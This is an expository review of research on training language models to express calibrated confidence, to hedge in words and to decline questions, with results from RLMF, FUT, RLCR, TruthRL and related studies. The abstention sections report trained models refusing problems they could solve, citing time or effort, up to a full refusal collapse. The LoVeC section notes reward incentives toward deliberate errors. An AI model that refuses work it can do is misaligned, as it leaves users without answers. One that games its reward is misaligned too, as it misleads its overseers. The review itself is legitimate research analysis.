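The second stage needs a dictionary that gives each hedge a confidence value. Liu and colleagues built theirs from two collections of human ratings: a 2023 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider and a larger dataset from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025). Each hedge's value is its average rating. The hedges in the larger dataset appear inside whole sentences, so Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to extract them, which it did almost perfectly on 300 examples they had labelled themselves. They then sorted the hedges into bins 0.05 wide.

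Suppose the trained model writes "The bridge opened in 1932" with a confidence of 0.35. The sentence goes through these steps:

1. Software finds the bin for 0.35. This score lies on the edge between two bins, so suppose it goes into the upper one, which holds hedges with average ratings from 0.35 to 0.40.
2. The software draws 20 hedges at random from that bin.
3. It sends the whole answer, the hedges for each sentence and a description of the reader to the rewriting model. The prompt does not include the question.
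4. The rewriting model removes any hedge already in the sentence, chooses one or more from the list and works them in. Its instructions forbid it to add, remove or change facts, or to repeat the same phrases.

For a student, the result might be "I have a vague idea that the bridge opened in 1932, but do check". For a formal report, it might be "The bridge may have opened in 1932, although this date is doubtful". These sentences are invented, and the real wording would depend on the 20 hedges.

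To measure faithfulness, a judge model then rates how confident the new sentence sounds. If the intrinsic confidence is 0.30, the original number is off by 0.05, so its faithfulness is 0.95. A rating of 0.45 for the new wording would lower faithfulness to 0.85, while a rating of 0.30 would raise it to 1, even though the rewriting model had no additional information about the first model's confidence.

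Offering more hedges per sentence raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on cMFG*, the revised faithfulness measure, from 0.77 with five hedges to 0.80 with ten and 0.82 with 20. The total difference of 0.05 is not much smaller than the 0.07 that Liu and colleagues credit to self-judgement in the first stage, although they call these three scores comparable.

### How much faithfulness survives the rewriting

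On average, the words are about as faithful as the numbers:

| Model | cMFG* of the numbers | cMFG* after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Scores on individual datasets changed more. Qwen3-4B's score on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, rose from 0.81 to 0.91, while Qwen3-8B's score on SimpleQA fell from 0.86 to 0.80. A rewrite adds no information about the first model's confidence, so the large rise probably means the judge's ratings happened to offset errors in the numbers.

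The choice of rewriting model mattered little. The averages for Llama and Qwen3-8B were 0.82 and 0.83 with either Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or Qwen3-8B as the rewriter, and 0.79 and 0.84 with GPT-5-Mini. A developer can therefore use a small open model for the rewriting. Editing each sentence separately and then polishing the whole answer took more work and gave slightly lower scores, 0.80 and 0.82.

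In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both rewrote the answers and judged how confident they sounded. If it assigns 35% to a phrase that most people read as 50%, the faithfulness score will be too high. The dictionary reduces this risk somewhat because it comes from human ratings. Trying other rewriting models helps less, since the judge apparently stayed the same. A better check would be to show people the rewritten answers, ask how confident each sentence sounds, and compare their replies with the original confidence scores.

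### What the human study tested

In the RLMF paper, Liu and colleagues tested which answers people preferred. They drew 20 questions from each of three datasets and collected answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 120 examples. They paired each dataset with an imagined user: an undergraduate revising for an exam, a doctoral student checking facts for a publication, or a consultant with clients to advise. For every example, three graduate students who work with language models saw three answers from the full RLMF system and three from a model trained with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), Eikema and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues randomized the order and names of the two systems.

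| Criterion | Win rate of RLMF with rewriting |
|---|---|
| Variety of hedges | 98% |
| Naturalness | 98% |
| Helpfulness | 95% |
| Fit with the user's situation | 96% |

A tie counted as half a win. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The result is convincing as a comparison of writing style. FUT uses nine fixed phrases, while the rewriting model gets 20 hedges for every sentence and an instruction to suit the reader. FUT's formula is also easy to recognise, so hiding the names probably did little to conceal which system was which.

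The study provides much less evidence about RLMF's training, because FUT was the only baseline and its answers did not go through the rewriting model. Rewriting FUT's answers too, or rewriting the confidence scores from standard reinforcement learning, would show how much of the preference comes from the rewriting stage alone. The helpfulness ratings are opinions about whether the hedges would help a user decide what to trust. The study did not measure whether readers trusted correct answers more, and the three specialists may read hedges differently from the public.

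### Getting hedges from one model

The alternative that takes the least compute is a better prompt. In *MetaFaith* (Liu et al., EMNLP 2025), one model writes instructions for another. The most effective kind describes the second model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. Liu and colleagues generated 20 such prompts, half with GPT-4o and half with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the choice of prompt barely affected the results.

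On PopQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 for faithfulness on the original measure, cMFG, when simply asked to express uncertainty, and 0.75 with the full MetaFaith prompts. It scored 0.68 or 0.69 when the prompts included examples of hedges without the description of self-awareness, and 0.72 with the description but no examples, so either one alone provides most of the improvement. In a separate human study, MetaFaith's answers won 83% of comparisons with those from the simple request.

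FUT trains the model itself to hedge. Eikema and colleagues had each model answer 5,654 PopQA questions ten times, measured how far each answer agreed with the others, and looked up the matching hedge in a table. Another language model added the hedge to the answer, and the original model was then trained to imitate the hedged answers. Creating the data took 15 hours and training about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor. The table below shows the hedges and how often OLMo 2 13B, one of the trained models, used them on 932 test questions.

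| Confidence | Hedge | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.10 | Impossible | 33.9% |
| 0.10–0.20 | Almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 0.20–0.30 | Unlikely | 3.0% |
| 0.30–0.40 | Somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 0.40–0.55 | Possible | 7.2% |
| 0.55–0.70 | Likely | 6.4% |
| 0.70–0.80 | Quite likely | 3.0% |
| 0.80–0.90 | Very likely | 7.5% |
| 0.90–1 | Certain | 1.8% |

More than half of the answers were worded as impossible or almost impossible. One response to a question about who directed the film Two of Us was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us", which does not answer the question. If the model would rarely repeat a guess, the guess is weak, but that is not a reason to rule it out. "My best guess is" expresses the same doubt and still answers the question. RLMF's dictionary does not separate these two kinds of hedge either, because it gives each phrase only one number,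 so the rewriting model has to choose a suitable phrase.

Hedging admissions of ignorance causes similar trouble. After FUT training, Llama answered one question by saying it was "quite likely" that it did not know the answer. RLMF could produce the same kind of sentence. In one published example, the trained Llama gave a confidence of 0.38 to its statement that it did not know who wrote a film. A hedge matching that score would make the model sound unsure whether it knew.

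FUT made three models more faithful on PopQA, raising cMFG from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. These scores are close to the 0.75 that a model would earn by always stating 50% confidence. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that predicts a number. It scored 0.81 on PopQA, compared with 0.78 for the version with hedges, so using words instead of numbers reduced faithfulness only slightly. For OLMo 2 13B, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across three sets of questions.

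The RLMF paper compares the methods on the same four models, averaged over ten datasets:

| Model | Untrained | MetaFaith | FUT | RLMF with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

RLMF outperforms FUT and MetaFaith by a large and consistent margin. It also had a training advantage, since its warm-up used questions from all ten datasets, while FUT used only PopQA for training and MetaFaith involved no training. MetaFaith is the only one of the three that a developer can use without access to the model's parameters.

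### Confidence in long answers

A single confidence score is less useful for a long answer, because one paragraph can mix solid facts with guesses. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to put a confidence score, a whole number from 0 to 10, after every sentence. It uses numbers instead of hedges because software can read them easily and they don't change the wording of the sentences. An application in medicine or law could then keep only the high-confidence statements.

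LoVeC aims for factual calibration. A fact-checking model with access to evidence scores each sentence, and the reward depends on how well the stated confidence matches that score. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, f for the fact-check and c for the confidence, the central part of the reward is the average over all sentences of:

f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

This is log loss applied to each sentence, so it creates the same incentive for deliberate errors as in short answers. Zhang and colleagues add rewards for format and informativeness to maintain text quality. They also offer a version that learns from pairs of answers with identical text, one with the fact-checker's scores and the other with random wrong scores. Because the text is the same in both, this version removes the incentive to write worse sentences.

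The LoVeC paper tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It on three sets of questions that call for long answers. LoVeC was better calibrated than methods that compare repeated answers, and about 20 times faster. Its scores could also go through RLMF's rewriting stage, which works with any number attached to a sentence, and the hedges would then reflect how likely each sentence is to be true. Neither paper tests this combination.

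### What "likely" means to a model and to a reader

RLMF fixes the meanings of hedges from outside, using a dictionary based on human ratings, and a good reason to do so is that models may not use hedges consistently across tasks. If a model always said "likely" when about 80% of its repeated answers agreed, a developer could measure this once and translate the word for users. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by estimating the intrinsic confidence behind each hedge on different kinds of task. The models ranked the hedges in a somewhat similar order from task to task, but the confidence levels behind different hedges were hard to tell apart when the task changed. A translation based on trivia questions could therefore mislead users who ask about mathematics.

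People also disagree about what hedges mean. FUT's table, which draws on a review of studies of how people read such words, puts "likely" between 0.55 and 0.70, lower than the 0.767 rating in the RLMF judge's prompt. RLMF's dictionary keeps only the average rating of each hedge, which can hide large differences between readers. If half of them take a hedge to mean 20% and the other half 50%, its average is 35%. The hedge would then seem to match a sentence with a confidence of 0.35 perfectly, but every reader's interpretation would be 15 percentage points too low or too high.

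Training the first model further cannot fix this. A developer could choose hedges that people rate similarly, or show the confidence score beside the hedge. Eikema and colleagues suggest adapting the hedges to how each user understands them. All of this work is in English, and hedging customs differ between languages and cultures.

RLMF trains the first model to write confidence scores in tags, and Liu and colleagues do not test whether it also hedges better in ordinary prose. If the rewriting model introduces a mistake, the first model's confidence score does not account for it. Rewriting also adds a second round of generation before the user can read each answer.

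Training the first model to imitate the rewritten answers might remove the need for the second model, and FUT's results give some reason for optimism. When Eikema and colleagues replaced their nine hedges with nine others, or switched at random between the two sets, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.80 both times, slightly above its 0.78 with the original hedges. FUT's repetitiveness may therefore come from its short list of phrases, which a developer could easily lengthen.

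## What the training does to accuracy and to admissions of ignorance

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After training, it declines to answer 30 of them, 25 of which it would have got wrong. It now gives 55 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so its errors have fallen by more than half, although its knowledge hasn't changed. If the model had instead answered every question but stated lower confidence in those 30 answers than in the rest, a user could have got the same result by ignoring them. Studies of confidence training often report fewer errors, which may come from better answers, more refusals or more useful stated confidence.

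### Better confidence adds no knowledge

RLCR barely changed accuracy on the questions it trained on, and the large losses in earlier sections came mostly from rewards that encouraged deliberate errors or from narrow warm-ups. Large gains are just as rare. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with RLCR's reward and tested it on the obscure facts of SimpleQA. The model became better at spotting its wrong answers, with its AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70, but it learned none of the facts, and its accuracy went from 6.2% to 5.8%.

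Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward on factual questions. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but the share of errors stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. They also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in its reasoning whenever a step looked unreliable, and average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. This increase may not reflect a gain in knowledge, because the share of responses with a final answer also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. If the accuracy figures count unfinished responses as wrong, about 30% of the finished answers were right before training and 29% afterwards.

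Guo and colleagues used the marker, together with a small classifier on the model's activations, to decide when to look up documents. This triggered a search for 88% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. Any knowledge the search adds comes from the documents.

### Voting with confidence

Confidence can raise accuracy without outside help if the model answers a question several times and software chooses among the answers. Suppose five attempts at a date give these results:

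| Answer | Stated confidence | Votes | Total confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 1962 | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 | 1.7 |

A majority vote chooses 1961, and a vote weighted by confidence chooses 1962. If 1962 is right, two of the attempts had already found it, and the confidence only helped the software select it. Weighting can help only if confidence differs between attempts at the same question. A model that stated 0.4 for every answer to a hard question and 0.9 for every answer to an easy one could be perfectly calibrated, but its weighted vote would always match the majority vote.

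Damani and colleagues tested this with the RLCR model they trained on HotpotQA. Averaged over seven datasets, confidence-weighted voting was more accurate than majority voting, taking the single most confident answer, and two methods based on token probabilities. They show the gain in a graph but do not state its size. They also found that confidence varied more between separate attempts at a question than between repeated analyses of one answer, so it seems to depend on the particular answer.

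If only one answer can be right, the model's confidence in the different answers should add up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other subjects, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Wrong answers then get too much weight in the vote.

### When it pays to answer

A model that is allowed to decline needs a rule for when to do so. Let a right answer score 1 and an admission of ignorance 0, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

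p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. One with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 10 gives 91%, and a penalty of 100 gives 99%.

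This rule leads directly to RLCR's reward. Multiplying every score by 1 − t changes none of the decisions, and it makes a right answer worth 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an admission still 0. Now suppose the model states a confidence q once, and software shows the answer only to users whose threshold is below q. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives:

- Right answer: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2
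- Wrong answer: ∫₀^q (−t) dt = −q²/2

Doubling these gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. These are the same as RLCR's rewards, since its reward for a right answer, 1 − (1 − q)², expands to 2q − q². RLCR therefore trains a model to serve users with all possible thresholds at once.

The derivation also gives RLCR's squared penalty a practical meaning. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states 90%, users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 see an answer they would be better off without. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss across all users is 0.045, half the squared gap between 0.9 and 0.6.

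Wu and colleagues derived RLCR's reward in this way, using a different scale for the scores. They also tried weighting thresholds near 0 and 1 more heavily, which gives a limited form of log loss. Tan and colleagues prove that any weighting of the thresholds gives a reward that never favours a deliberate error. They also prove that every such reward is a weighted average of this kind, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers. A developer who knows that most users want at least 90% certainty could therefore weight the reward towards high thresholds.

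RLCR gives a model no reason to say "I don't know". If the grader counts that response as wrong, it earns at most 0, while a guess with probability p of being correct earns p² on average if the model states its confidence honestly. The refusals have to come from a threshold that software applies afterwards.

### Training a model to decline

The alternative is to include the penalty in training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty, using 3,994 hard competition problems. They compared each copy with the same RLCR model, which declined to answer whenever its confidence fell below the threshold for that penalty. The table gives percentages over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 other problems. The researchers also used these problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the results may slightly overstate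 how well the models perform.

| Penalty | Abstention training: right | Wrong | Declined | RLCR with threshold: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 87.3 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | 2.6 | 54.7 |

With abstention training, a penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced errors by only 2.5 points, while right answers fell by 19 points.

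RLCR does about as well at low penalties but much worse at 10, where it scores about 17 points per 100 questions, compared with 35 for the model trained for that penalty. This is partly because RLCR's stated confidence was clustered. Its results for penalties of 2 and 5 are almost identical, so it hardly ever stated a confidence between 67% and 83%. It gave many answers with a confidence between 83% and 91%, and about 92% of those were right. That made them barely worth giving at a penalty of 10, but the 91% threshold excluded them. Lowering the threshold to 83% would have raised RLCR's score to about 23. Developers should therefore set the threshold from measured accuracy rather than assume that the stated confidence is accurate.

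RLCR has the advantage that one model can serve every threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to achieve this with abstention training, by stating a varying penalty in the prompt. The share of problems the model declined then varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. Wu and colleagues' model also barely responded to the stated threshold, and it declined too often even when errors carried no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports more success with a method that trains one model to follow a requested confidence level. The method achieved competitive calibration and largely preserved the model's general abilities.

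Mohamadi and colleagues also combined the separate models, giving each problem to the most cautious model first and passing it to the next whenever a model declined to answer. This got 90.0% of problems right with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. The model trained without a penalty got 88.5% right with one attempt and 91.1% with a majority vote over 16 attempts.

### The same idea on factual questions

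*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an admission of ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. An admission therefore has a positive advantage whenever its group contains more wrong answers than right ones. In a group with one admission, one right answer and two wrong ones, the mean reward is −0.25, so the admission's advantage is +0.25. With a reward for correctness alone, the admission's advantage would be −0.25.

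Training used CRAG, a set of factual questions, and testing used CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives average percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. "Two-way" means a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

| Documents | Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| No | Two-way | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
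| No | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Yes | Untrained | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Yes | Two-way | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, TruthRL cut errors by more than half but gave slightly fewer right answers than the untrained model. With documents, it gave more right answers than the untrained model, but 7.8 fewer per 100 questions than the two-way reward. It also gave 28.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 than the two-way reward. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

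Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for declining. By the same reasoning as before, these move the threshold from 50% to 25% and 75% respectively. On CRAG with documents, the model declined 15% of questions with the lowest reward, 24% with a reward of 0 and 34% with the highest. They conclude that 0 is best, but their test also scores an admission of ignorance as 0, and the best reward depends on how much an admission is worth to users. If it were worth half a point, the model trained with the highest reward would score 51.6, against 49.2 for the model trained with a reward of 0.

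Fewer right answers do not necessarily mean that the model has lost ability. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, giving it half a point for declining to answer, then told it never to decline. It got 62.1% right, about the same as models trained with RLCR and RLVR. They warn that such training could still limit learning, because a model that declines hard questions no longer trains on answering them. Its stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.31, but its training had not rewarded it for stating its confidence as a number.

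### Declining too much

Training a model to imitate admissions of ignorance can make it decline questions on new subjects that it could answer before. Wei and colleagues tested one such method, R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in all 256 attempts. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama declined 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got 2% right, down from 83% before the training. With TruthRL, it got 85% right and declined 3%.

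Reinforcement learning can also make a model decline problems that it could solve. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They list five puzzles that the model had solved in 86% to 100% of attempts when errors carried no penalty. With a penalty of 10 for errors, it declined these in 69% to 100% of attempts. In one case it followed the same reasoning as the successful solution, then declined just before the end. Of the 44 refusals they examined, 59% mentioned time or effort, for example that the puzzle was taking too long.

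Around step 80 of the same training, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it eventually declined everything. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. If a group contains only errors and refusals, the refusals always have a positive advantage, so they can quickly become more common early in training. Once every completion in a group is a refusal, the model learns nothing more from that question.

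Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, produced this collapse deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points overall. On 500 easy questions held out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps, though the model still got 94% to 97% of them right when made to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the probability stayed at 100%, so training on the hard questions had made the model decline in general.

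A collapsed model is unlikely to recover because it rarely answers, and so is rarely rewarded for answering. If it answers once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 300 groups of 32 attempts contains an answer. Penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour, as many developers do, may not prevent this, because Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull fades at the same rate as the reward's. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did recover, but only partly and after more than 6,000 steps. The average reward can rise during a collapse, so it is not a reliable warning. If a model averages −0.3 when it answers everything, declining everything raises its average to 0.

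GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes another problem. Suppose a group has three refusals and one answer, and an error loses 9 points. If the answer is wrong, the division changes its advantage from −6.75 to −1.73. If it is right, its advantage changes from +0.75 to +1.73. The division therefore reduces the effective penalty from 9 to 1, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 90% to 50%. This happens whenever answers are so rare that a group contains at most one.

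TruthRL's penalty was 1 from the start, so the division could not weaken it in this way. Its Llama model with documents also began with more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG. The Qwen model without documents began with far more wrong answers than right ones but ended up declining only about two-thirds of the questions, so a model that starts this way does not always learn to decline every question. Che and colleagues made their model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and they did not test refusals in free text.

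Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training, reward it for correctness and calibrated confidence, and apply the threshold only when the model is in use. A version of RLCR's reward that doubles the credit for correctness raised the smaller model's share of questions above the threshold from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence from the model's activations, so we don't yet know whether stated confidence would work as well.

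### Questions with no answer

TruthRL does well on questions that have an answer but are too hard for the model. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method got right, it declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while some models trained only for accuracy were wrong nearly every time.

When a question has a false premise, the grader should count pointing that out as a correct answer. If someone asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, the best response is to say confidently that he won only one. A grader that counts this as declining gives it 0 points, the same as "I don't know", so training doesn't reward the model for pointing out the mistake. Confidence training also needs to separate correcting a question from declining to answer it, because a low confidence score shows only that the answer may be wrong, not that the question is faulty.

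AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle unanswerable questions. Damani and colleagues summarise it as showing that language models struggle to abstain when they should, and that training for reasoning often makes this worse. The TruthRL results fit this pattern, since the two-way reward almost eliminated refusals.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. They argue that models keep guessing as a result, because developers want their models to score well. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions of existing tests. For example, the model would be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points.

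Mohamadi and colleagues tried such instructions on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with penalties of up to 100. No model declined to answer any of 1,273 medical exam questions, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100, even the best model would have averaged about minus five points per question, while declining every question would have scored zero. On graduate-level science questions, some models did respond to the instructions, and GPT-4o went from declining 5% of questions to 21%. These models are now old, but the results suggest that new instructions alone won't change a model's behaviour much. The results don't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose argument is about what developers choose to train for.

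Che and colleagues raise a different objection, that a good way to score a test can be a bad way to train a model. They cite AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark that subtracts a point for each error. At least 33 of the more than 36 models tested scored below zero. Training those models on that score could start the kind of collapse they describe. Developers could avoid this by using the penalty only to compare models and training them with a confidence reward.

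Wu and colleagues asked several commercial models from 2025 to state their confidence on SimpleQA, and the results show how much a test of accuracy alone can miss. The last column is the Brier score calculated for a model that always states its own accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
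| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with RLCR's reward | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The small model's calibration does rival that of Gemini and Grok, as Wu and colleagues say, but all three did much worse than stating the same confidence for every question would have done. Only GPT-5 clearly did better than that. Gemini would lead an ordinary ranking by number of correct answers. But if each model declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 50%, GPT-5 would make the right choice on 73% of questions, either by answering correctly or by withholding a wrong answer, and Gemini on 55%.

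## Testing whether the model has learned to judge itself

GPT-5's stated confidence separated its right and wrong answers on SimpleQA fairly well, but a good score doesn't show what the confidence depends on. Training could teach a model to do any of three things:

- recognise answers that are probably wrong, including ones it would repeat every time
- report how strongly it favours one answer over the alternatives, whether or not that answer is right
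- associate topics, wordings or other surface features of a question with success or failure

Any of these could give good calibration on a subject the model trained on, but they should behave differently on a new subject, and especially on errors the model makes consistently.

| Confidence depends on | Familiar subject | New subject | A wrong answer the model always repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising errors | Matches accuracy | Still matches accuracy | Low |
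| Agreement among possible answers | Good if agreement matches accuracy | Good only if agreement matches accuracy there too | High |
| Surface features | Matches the average for that type of question | Unreliable | Depends on the type of question |

### Predicting accuracy before answering

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict the probability they would give to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The models made this prediction before answering, so they had no written answer to check. The five datasets covered academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic, with either four or ten options per question.

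The researchers kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training. In arithmetic they held out multiplication by one-digit numbers, which is close to the addition, subtraction and harder multiplication that the models trained on. They used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, and read each prediction from the model's activations instead of its text. The training left each model unable to answer questions, so an altered copy predicted the original's accuracy.

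They compared the predictions with accuracy, meaning the probability of the correct option, and with consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are. For M options with probabilities p:

consistency = 1 − (−Σ p ln p) / ln M

| Probabilities, correct option first | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
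| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The second row shows a consistent error. The model is as consistent as in the first row, but it almost never picks the right option.

Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, though some of the improvement may come from reading activations instead of text. The results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, show what the predictions followed:

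| Held-out questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medicine, the model's predictions were far too high for many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although its real accuracy often did. One would expect this of a model that can detect only how strongly it favours its answer. If it has no favourite among four options, its best estimate is 25%. To predict a lower accuracy, it would need some sign that the option it favours is wrong.

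Across the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the academic and medical questions, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic. Testing each trained model on all five datasets showed that arithmetic is not simply easier to judge:

| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
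| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Models trained on other subjects also followed consistency on arithmetic. Yax and colleagues therefore think the deciding factor is how close a question is to the training data. They measured the distance between each of 38,581 test questions and its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more the prediction tended to match consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Part of this correlation may only reflect the difference between subjects, because the arithmetic questions are so similar to one another.

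The models learned to follow consistency early in training. On the academic and medical sets, they later learned to predict their accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics. The link to consistency remained when the researchers retrained the models with predictions read from the middle of the network, before the answer probabilities take their final form. The accuracy advantage on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

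Yax and colleagues describe consistency as first-person knowledge, because the model reads its own internal state. They compare the accuracy signal to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer similar questions. If they are right, the predictions that look best on familiar subjects involve less self-knowledge than the weaker ones on new subjects. They did not test this directly by training a second model to make the same predictions.

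If the model's confidence follows its consistency, then on a new subject it would state about the same confidence in an error it always repeats as in a right answer it always repeats, and the user would have no warning of the error. This would satisfy the faithful target but not the factual one.

### Changing confidence from the inside

A correlation cannot show that a model uses its confidence for anything. The experiment in which Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma 3 27B's activations can, because it changed the confidence signal while the model decided whether to answer or abstain:

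1. They picked 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with a large gap between the probability of its answer and that of the abstention option, and 25 with a small gap.
2. They subtracted the average activations of the small-gap group from those of the large-gap group. The result is a direction that points from doubt towards confidence.
3. They added a small multiple of this direction, or of its opposite, to the activations while the model answered 500 other questions.

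The model abstained on 28.2% of the questions without interference, 66.5% under the strongest push towards doubt and 7.0% under the strongest push towards confidence. In a statistical breakdown, 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstention option and the answers, and 26% from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence. The 67% is less informative than it sounds because the measure behind it includes the probability of the abstention option, which is almost the same thing as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

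The signal clearly affects whether the model abstains, but it is a weak indicator of which answers are right. When pushed hardest towards doubt, the model answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When pushed hardest towards confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If the signal identified errors well, the model should have been much more accurate on the third it answered. A predictor trained on the activations just before the answer also separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59.

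Surface features of the questions explained little of the abstention in GPT-4o, the model the team analysed most fully. But the team's measure of topic and wording kept only 23% of the variation in the questions' text embeddings, so it could have missed subtler cues.

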